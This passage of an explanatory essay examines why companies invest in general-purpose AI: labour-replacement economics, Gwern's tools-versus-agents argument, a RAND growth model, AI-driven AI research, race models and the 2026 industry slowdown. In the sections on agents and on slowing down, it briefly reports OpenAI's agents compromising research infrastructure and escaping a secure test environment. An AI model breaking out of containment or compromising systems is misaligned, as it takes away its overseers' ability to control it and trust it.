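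A developer may also earn less than the most an employer would pay, because competition can push the price down. If the replacement sells for $10,000, it brings in only $2,000 more than the weaker tool could at its highest price, and the employer keeps the other $70,000.

AI companies describe their market in terms of work. Before it went public, Anthropic told investors that the work of the world's knowledge workers was worth more than $40 trillion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. SpaceX had earlier claimed a market of $28.5 trillion, most of it for AI. But Anthropic wrote about making those workers more productive, not replacing them. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was less than a thousandth of the $40 trillion.

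Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI, announced in January 2026 that AGI had arrived. It said that the legal products Harvey and Legora "function as associates" and that Juicebox "functions as a recruiter". Liu objects in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence* that such systems can't be trusted with unfamiliar situations. When Liu asked ChatGPT about that month's crisis over Greenland, it kept answering that the crisis was not real, even after Liu cited news reports. An employer who had replaced an analyst with ChatGPT would still have needed someone to catch the mistake.

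Sequoia's examples are also narrow products. Replacing a recruiter, like replacing a taxi driver, requires autonomy but not generality. The labour argument supports investing in general systems only if the job needs a wide range of skills, or if one general model is the cheapest way to build many different replacements.

### Why tools might give way to agents

Gwern, an independent researcher, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, on economic and technical grounds, that competition will favour agents even if tools are safer. Gwern uses "tool AI" more strictly than Aguirre does, to mean a system that only supplies information and leaves every action to a person.

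The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the slowest step limits how much faster a process can get. Suppose a bank's AI spends five minutes on a loan application and an employee takes another five to approve it. Even if the AI became instantaneous, the bank could only double its speed while the employee remained. Removing the employee would at first cut the time from ten minutes to five. Once the AI needs only one second, removing the employee would cut the time from about five minutes to one second, so the speedup from replacing the employee grows as the AI improves.

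Keeping people involved can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players may consult a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, the humans contributed less, and from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own errors, including misclicks. People who rely on a system may lose the skill they need to check it. And users generally want the result itself rather than help producing it.

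The technical half of the argument is that agents learn better. A system that learns from a fixed dataset is limited to what people collected. If that is 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, more dog photographs will hardly help, but a system that can choose its own data will select cats. It can also spend more computation on difficult cases, or run experiments. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing games and learning from the results.

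Gwern argues that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving answers. This holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern also concedes that agents can be harder to build and need much more computation to train.

If both halves of the argument are right, a company that uses only tools will lose to one that uses agents. Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters could slow this down, and one of the essay's own examples suggests they might matter a lot. High-speed trading firms trade too fast for people to approve each trade, and when Knight Capital's system went wrong, the losses mounted before anyone could fix it. An agent that is better on average can still be a bad purchase if its worst mistakes are large enough.

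Trading programs and AlphaGo are also narrow. Like the labour argument, Gwern's case for agents is mostly a case for autonomy.

### Two replies, and what happened next

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people will build agents but disagrees about where their intelligence comes from. He thinks it is very hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than learning to predict a huge, fixed collection of data. He estimates that 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict text, and a little extra training turned the result into a chatbot. He compares the predictor to a forklift, which does the lifting for whatever lighter system controls it.

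If Barak is right, the same general predictor can serve both tools and agents, so a developer can spend most of its money before choosing between them. That makes the predictor a safer investment. But developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that Gwern emphasises. *AGI is not a milestone* identifies it as the key innovation in OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that learned to search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning. Newer agents still start from a large predictor, but Barak's figure for GPT-3.5 may be a poor guide to how much of their ability comes from that predictor.

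Eric Drexler, who writes about future technologies, replied in 2019 by describing many AI services that each do a bounded task and together cover much of what a general system could do. In Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to outcompete agents economically despite the advantages of agents. A company might use one service to translate a contract and another to check it, without handing the whole negotiation to either. AI could then replace a great deal of labour without any single general agent, but someone would still have to connect the services, as with the home insurance claim.

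Since 2025, agents have spread quickly in at least one kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work.

This supports Gwern's claim about demand more than Drexler's, because the researchers chose systems that act and can take on many kinds of task. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. One person supervising several general agents doesn't fit either Gwern's essay or Drexler's reply very well.

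This autonomy has also caused problems. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.

### Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), Tobias Sytsma of the research organisation RAND estimates what a whole economy might gain from agents by comparing two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI consists of narrow systems that assist people. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, without supervision, and can multiply.

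Both economies follow the same basic formula:

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

- Y is output, or gross domestic product (GDP).
- K is physical capital, such as buildings and machines.
- A is the level of technology.
- L is labour.

In Tool World, L is the number of human workers, which grows only as fast as the population, by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045. In Agent World, L also includes AI agents, whose number depends on how much computing power the economy has built. If an economy of 100 workers adds 100 agents, each as productive as a person, L doubles and output rises by 57%, even before anyone invests in more buildings and machines.

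A second equation determines how quickly technology improves. More researchers produce more ideas, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. AI affects this equation differently in the two futures:

| | Tool World | Agent World |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in ordinary work | No direct contribution | Each agent does the work of 1 to 10 people |
| AI in research | Each researcher becomes 10% to 90% more productive | Each agent does the work of 1 to 20 researchers |
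| What limits the workforce | Population | Investment in computing |

Sytsma assumes that computing gets 15% cheaper every year and that society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on it. From some year between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also let each unit of computing support more agents. Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time with a different random combination. The results were:

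| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median gap of 2.6 points. By 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's. A few extreme runs, some of which left Agent World several orders of magnitude richer, raise that average a lot. At the two median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as rich after 20 years, though that is still a very large gain.

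Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year, when agents were inefficient and computing was scarce. Agents improved growth only slightly when they made up less than a quarter of researchers. The largest gains came when they made up at least 90%, and in those runs Agent World was growing more than 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045.

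### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage unsurprising because the model ties Tool World, but not Agent World, to human population growth. The model's treatment of ordinary work matters as much. In the model, tools raise output only by helping researchers find new ideas, so an accountant who works twice as fast with AI does not directly raise Tool World's GDP. Counting that gain would narrow the gap between the two worlds.

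The model also treats agents as perfect substitutes for people. Sytsma notes that studies suggest that existing AI complements human labour, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. If that remained true of more advanced systems, the supply of people would limit growth in Agent World as well, making it much slower.

Tool World's systems are narrow and assistive, while Agent World's are general and autonomous. For explaining where investment goes, the biggest problem is that the comparison changes both traits at once. The comparison doesn't include a third economy in which thousands of specialised agents each replace one kind of worker, as Drexler's picture might allow. If such agents could also do research, that economy might grow nearly as fast as Agent World, so we can't treat the 3.8 points as the value of generality.

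Agent World also has no accidents, sabotage or mass unemployment, because Sytsma assumes that developers have solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want) and that workers move smoothly to other jobs. Sytsma estimates that the safety benefits of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for its slower growth until 2045, with the lower figure for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. That is a small amount if the alternative carries a real chance of catastrophe. But an investor in an AI company has little reason to count those benefits, since most of them would go to other people.

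If agents can start to multiply one year earlier, the gain in the model is worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median run, and from 20% to 380% across most runs.

Investors would receive only part of these economy-wide gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators in the second half of the twentieth century kept only a few per cent of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers. If an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of America's, grew at Sytsma's median rates, it would produce about $29 trillion a year more by 2045 in Agent World than in Tool World. If AI developers kept 3% of that, they would collect almost $0.9 trillion a year. So a small share of the gains could still justify very heavy investment, provided that the growth happens and competition leaves developers with that share.

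### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer of general-purpose AI can also profit from using it to replace or assist its own staff. A model that writes code and analyses experiments can help to build its successor, so the developer gains before selling anything. Few narrow systems offer a similar benefit. A better mammogram reader, for example, does almost nothing to help its maker build the next one.

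OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic has similar hopes. The newsletter thezvi reads Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing as putting AI-driven AI research at the core of its business plan. Zvi's *AI #193* quotes a later version of the filing, in which Anthropic warned that AI might "imminently" speed up progress enough to meet the company's own definition of dramatic acceleration.

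OpenAI's second report of the year on this subject, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), came out in November. It estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 35% of those that involved launching it and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that they succeeded at 72% of technical questions and 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. It also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models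 may not account for all of the improvement over time.

OpenAI's researchers seem to value help from AI highly. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. To keep their coding agents for three months, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

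These figures suggest that AI can be worth a lot of money without fully replacing workers. The agents still need supervision, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct. Yet researchers would give up two-fifths of their colleagues to keep the agents. The evidence is not neutral, since OpenAI sells these agents, its staff don't pay list prices for them, and nobody had to give up any colleagues.

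It is less clear how much faster AI itself is improving. In October each researcher's agents ran for about 11 times as long as in May. iXBT reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's own estimate for the field since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, but the difference between them is much smaller than the elevenfold increase in agent use.

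Amdahl's law may be part of the reason. If half of a research project's time is spent waiting for computers to finish experiments, automating everything else can at most double the project's speed. OpenAI lists computing power as one such limit and expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time. People also still supply most of the main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, but those who worked on the later stages of training credited people with every idea they named.

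Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. A developer can still profit without a fully automated researcher, because the same staff can run more experiments if agents take over enough of the monitoring and debugging.

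### Slow adoption

Replacing labour may take much longer to become profitable outside AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues consider AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the models do. AI might find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found quicker ways to test drugs.

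*AGI is not a milestone* argues that a new ability turns into economic growth only after companies build useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments settle the rules. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. The essay also expresses doubt that agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers, since employers will still have to test them and fit them into existing processes.

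Today's wages are also an unreliable basis for estimating future revenue, because when machines make a task cheap, its value falls and people move to work that machines can't yet do. If AI could write any contract for $1, contract writing would no longer be worth what companies now pay lawyers for it. The $40 trillion in Anthropic's filing is the value of work at present prices, and successful automation would lower many of those prices.

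Delay matters to investors even if the revenue eventually comes. At a 10% discount rate, a profit of $100 million is worth about $62 million today if it arrives in five years and about $15 million if it arrives in 20.

Recent evidence suggests that some companies are adopting AI very quickly while others have barely started. In the discussion that Zvi quotes from November 2026, the economist Samuel Hammond says that only about 50% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have adopted AI, and that spending is very low. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, says he occasionally meets companies in the top 100 that have no coding agents at all. A large European logistics company told an executive that German works councils prevented it from using AI. But Cisco plans to have two people rewrite 98% of its old code within two years, and Anthropic's sales to businesses have grown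 very quickly.

Slow adoption affects narrow AI as well. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but did much worse in hospitals, so it still needed slow testing and adjustment despite being narrow.

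Narayanan and Kapoor expect even general AI to become useful largely one field at a time, because the gap between a model's abilities and a reliable product varies so much from job to job. If they are right, developers of general models will often depend on application companies that know a particular field.

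## Do companies build general systems because their rivals do?

A company that doubts replacing labour will pay off soon may still build a general system because it fears what would happen if a competitor built one first. Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes American and Chinese technology companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars "to outdo each other". To know how much of that spending is due to rivalry, we would need to know how much each company would spend if the others stopped.

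### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between narrow and general AI, and earn these profits in billions of dollars a year:

| | B builds narrow AI | B builds general AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A builds narrow AI | A earns 5, B earns 5 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
| A builds general AI | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

Two companies, A and B, choosing between general and narrow AI can face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if B builds a narrow system, A earns 8 from a general system and 5 from a narrow one. If B builds a general system, A earns 3 from a general system and 1 from a narrow one. A general system is the better choice either way, and B faces the same payoffs. So both build general systems and earn 3 each, although each would earn 5 if both built narrow ones.

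Suppose instead that a company that builds the only general system earns 4 rather than 8, perhaps because customers are slow to adopt it. A company whose rival stays narrow should now stay narrow too, since 5 is more than 4. But a company whose rival builds a general system should still follow, since 3 is more than 1. It is therefore stable for both companies to stay narrow or for both to build general systems, and the result depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should build a general system if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will. A confident announcement from B could be enough to lead both companies to build one.

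Rivalry strengthens the incentive to build a general system, but the incentive must have another source. If a lone general system earned 4 and two competing ones earned 0.5 each, neither company would build one, whatever it expected the other to do. The payoff of 8 in the first game has to come from something such as economies of scale or savings on wages.

### Investing before a rival does

Rivalry can also make companies invest earlier. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and has an even chance of bringing in $24 billion or nothing, depending on demand for AI. Building it now is worth $2 billion on average. A company without competitors should instead wait a year to see what demand is like, because it would then build only if demand is strong, making $14 billion half the time, or $7 billion on average.

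But a rival might take the whole market during that year. If the chance of that is 50%, waiting is worth only $3.5 billion. Above about 71%, the company should build immediately. This risk can therefore lead a company to spend before it knows whether customers want the product. If two companies both do this and split the market, each loses $4 billion on average.

Nothing in this example requires the AI to be general. Two self-driving taxi companies could rush into the same city for the same reason.

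### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race is about safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI, each of which could go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
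- s is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (completely safe).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

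Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds d to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or when s reaches its maximum of 1. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they dislike each other more.

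If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. A team that trails by 0.2 in capability can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. To deter a bitter rival (e = 1) from doing this, the leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A leader that is a full point ahead can be completely safe.

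The surprising result is that knowing more makes the race more dangerous. For µ = 1.5, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
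| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In this model, a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Teams that know neither their own strength nor their rivals' all choose the same level of safety, and the overall risk is lower.

The model gives a reason why companies in a race would spend little on safety. It is less useful for explaining why they build general systems, because every team in the model has already decided to build the same powerful AI and cannot choose to build a narrow one instead.

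### What the race model leaves out

In a LessWrong discussion of *Racing to the Precipice*, one commenter proposed adding a government regulator and suggested that teams would have to make their AI safe in some respects just for it to work in the real world. A coding agent that deletes its customers' files is unsafe and hard to sell, so competition should push companies to fix such problems. Competition gives them less reason to prevent harm to people who are not customers.

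The length of the race matters too. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that teams that ignored safety won short races, at a cost to society, but that in some long races society would have gained from more risk-taking. According to the EA Forum's entry on AI races, the original model applies to technologies where the first team to finish gets a disproportionate share of the benefits. So far the AI market has been more like a series of short races, with each lead lasting months. Zhang and Zhang's model, in which every improvement by one company makes its rivals' models less valuable, probably describes this market better.

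Armstrong and colleagues also treat each team's capability as independent, but real companies learn from the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. A leader that speeds up therefore also speeds up its competitors, which makes being first less valuable.

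Rivalry can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly because job candidates ask for them. There is some evidence of this. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that after Anthropic promised not to release models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. But Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a leading company and that being ahead "accelerates the field". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, in the newsletter thezvi, objects that this encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety.

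### Do companies match each other's spending?

Executives often say that spending too little is a bigger risk than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors so in July 2024. In September 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in moving too slowly. Both were defending large budgets, so they had a reason to stress the risk of spending too little.

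People with less to gain made similar statements in 2026. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* notes. Companies have to disclose such risks, so the warning shows that Anthropic takes the pressure seriously but not how much it spends as a result.

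Not every AI company tries to outspend its rivals. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* discusses whether Anthropic is buying too little computing power given how soon Amodei expects very powerful AI. Amodei worries that the company could go bankrupt if growth falls short, which is a reason to limit spending even when competitors don't.

The timing of announcements is poor evidence that companies match each other. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. Three days later Meta said it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, but it could hardly have planned a budget of that size in response to Stargate in three days. Alphabet raised its 2025 spending plan from $75 billion in February to $85 billion in July, then to at least $91 billion in October. It may have been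 responding to Meta, but it told investors that its cloud customers wanted more computing than it could supply.

Companies may be reacting to the same evidence of demand rather than to each other. When ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, Google learned both that a rival had a successful chatbot and that millions of people wanted one. Either fact could have justified spending more. Debt is another possible cause. An AI researcher's blog post, *We Should Slow Down* (2026), says the two leading companies are driven both by competition and by the need to pay off their debts and justify their valuations. A company with large debts needs more revenue whether or not it has a rival.

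Apple is a good counterexample to the idea that rivalry forces every company to build a general system. It competes with Google in phones, yet it spent only about $13 billion on long-lived assets of all kinds in its 2025 financial year. In January 2026 it arranged to base its AI features on Google's Gemini. A company that fears being left without a general model can rent one if it trusts the supplier.

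A better test would be an event that slows one company down but gives no evidence about demand. A delay for safety reasons comes close, although it may also reveal that the next models are more dangerous than people thought.

### Can one company slow down?

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished a chatbot called Claude but decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The episode fits a game in which a company builds a general system even if its rival holds back.

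In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and said some forms of coordination would need government support because they were "legally challenging". The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

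The first game helps explain the dispute. The two companies together earn 6 when both build general systems and 10 when both stay narrow, so both would gain from a binding agreement to stay narrow. Such agreements raise antitrust concerns because the companies may gain at their customers' expense. But if a slowdown prevented serious accidents, people outside the market would benefit too.

The plaintiffs object to companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had asked for a narrow legal waiver for safety discussions, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies need not wait for one. The lawsuit could still make the companies' lawyers more cautious, which would leave each company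 to decide alone, as in the game.

The companies did sometimes slow down alone. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

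The delay may have a much smaller effect on what AI can do. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues. If researchers find a more efficient way to train during the six weeks, the new model can make up much of the lost time.

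Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project expects this wait to matter more. If Anthropic kept up the practice the whole time AI was automating AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later.

Outsiders cannot easily check the training delay. The blog techtrenches.dev points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing. In the blog's view, Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a filing carries legal risk.

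These delays count against the strongest version of the rivalry explanation, in which competition never allows a company to slow down. But they fit the race model, in which a bigger lead lets the leader take more safety precautions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed a slowdown. Researchers who examined Anthropic's internal data found that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so the company was still moving quickly even with a six-week delay.

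It is too early to know whether rivals will slow down in response. Within hours of Amodei's statement, OpenAI published its own, which proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI should become but set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

### Where the time and money went

There is no sign that the slowdown moved money to narrow AI. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic also began using restricted computer clusters for its most sensitive models. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities. These measures all make a general model safer or harder to steal.

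A longer slowdown would probably also leave companies selling general-purpose AI. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that companies that could no longer use their computers to develop new models could sell more access to existing ones or do safety research. One of its proposals would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That rule would help safety a great deal, but the customers would still be buying general-purpose AI.

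A developer could use spare chips to train a protein or weather model, but six weeks of spare computing would be a weak reason to enter a new business. Anthropic, for example, already has customers for Claude, and would need different data, staff and buyers for a weather model.

Stock prices also moved against narrow products. On the day of the announcement, shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, while Anthropic's rose 15.9%. Mynavi News links the fall to a passage in which Amodei described replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, which Claude helped to write. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially because a major stock index added Anthropic that day and funds that track the index had to buy its shares. Still, investors did not treat the delay as a reason to leave general-purpose AI.

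Regulation might strengthen the largest developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would be too expensive for newcomers. His proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so they would exempt a company that makes mammogram readers but apply to a start-up competing with Claude once its models were good enough.

### When competition produces specialists

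Companies often respond to a strong rival by offering something different. A new restaurant on a street with three pizzerias may do better selling noodles, even if more people want pizza. Suppose that in the first game, a price war cuts the earnings of two general developers from 3 each to 0.5 each. A company whose rival builds a general system now does better with a narrow product, which earns 1. A company whose rival stays narrow still does better with a general system, which earns 8. In the stable outcome, one company builds a general system and the other builds a narrow product, though each would prefer to be the one with the general system.

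A game in which companies make different choices is closer to the real market than one in which everyone makes the same choice. A handful of companies develop leading general models, and thousands of others sell something more specialised. A start-up with $20 million can't realistically become the next OpenAI, so it can either build a narrow product or build nothing. Price competition among general developers makes the narrow product more attractive because it lowers the cost of renting a model to build on.

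General developers also avoid competing with each other to some extent. Anthropic earns much of its revenue from coding and business customers, while OpenAI built its business around a chatbot for the public. But each can enter the other's market with the model it already has, and OpenAI's coding agent now competes with Anthropic's. Specialists that pay to use a general model face the same threat of entry from both companies. This threat is the "wrapper trap" in Zhang and Zhang's model.

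## Is the pursuit of power a separate cause?

Profit and rivalry may not be the only reasons to build general-purpose AI. Some critics think the people behind it want power, which can mean three different things:

- Companies want market power, the ability to raise prices without losing customers to rivals.
- Founders want personal control over a technology that they expect to be decisive.
- States want military and economic dominance.

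Market power is a way to make a profit, so it belongs with costs and market structure. But a founder or a state might spend money on AI without expecting to get it back.

People often confuse the desire for power with the belief that building AGI is a mission, or that someone will inevitably build it. A founder with either belief may want control only to keep AGI away from someone worse. Outsiders would struggle to tell this founder from one who simply wants power, because both would raise as much money as possible and give investors little say.

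### AGI as an argument for funding

The AI Now Institute describes AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments", a promise so large and vague that it can justify almost any expense or harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed the harm data centres do to the climate because he thought AGI was more likely than people to solve climate change. A company that sells software for reading mammograms can't argue this way, because it has to show that its product finds tumours.

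Such promises could steer money towards general systems even if nobody involved wanted power. The institute argues that the promises keep investors paying for chips and data centres, which strengthens the few companies that already control this infrastructure. It also thinks warnings about human extinction have a similar effect, because they make AI seem all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

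This explains how companies attract investors better than it explains why investors keep paying. The institute's case also relied on doubts that AGI was close. It cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, general models have reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad and Anthropic's revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year, so investors in 2026 could judge results as well as promises. The promise of AGI probably matters most for a company with no revenue, such as OpenAI in 2019.

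### The belief that someone will build it anyway

This belief is older than OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk later testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* also calls the passage to powerful AI "inevitable".

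Some people apply the same reasoning to countries. Amodei and others have proposed an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies builds powerful AI quickly, limits its adversaries' access to chips and uses its lead to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits with countries that join.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* that this plan is a delusion because if the West races, China will too, and both will neglect safety. He thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so the winner would probably lose control of its own system. He calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

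The disagreement depends on how likely each side thinks these outcomes are. Suppose a government values having its own safe AGI at 100, a world without AGI at 80, a rival's safe AGI at 20 and a loss of control at 0. If there is a 40% chance that whoever builds AGI loses control of it, building first is worth 60 and letting the rival build it is worth 12. The government should then build AGI if it thinks the rival has more than about a 29% chance of building it otherwise. If the risk of losing control is only 10%, building first is worth 90, which is more than the 80 for a world without AGI, so the government should build it whatever its rival does.

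Two governments that want power equally could make opposite choices about AGI. A government that trusts its rival to keep an agreement would hold back, while one that considers AGI inevitable would race to build it.

Tegmark proposes instead that each country allow AI tools that meet safety standards and hold back AGI until developers can show quantitatively that they can control it. Even a government that fears a Chinese victory more than a loss of control could build controllable tools and keep relying on nuclear deterrence. The argument for building AGI to keep it out of worse hands therefore holds only if a rival's AGI would overwhelm a country that had only tools.

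### What OpenAI's founders wrote about control

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company and its leaders for abandoning its charitable purpose. The case made many of the founders' private messages public. Most of the messages below come from OpenAI (2024). The company selected them to rebut Musk's account.

In July 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that with enough funding the organization had a real chance "at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Its best-known projects at the time, a program that played the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand, were narrow, but the founders saw them as steps towards AGI and as a way to impress donors. They had chosen general AI as their goal long before they had a product to sell.

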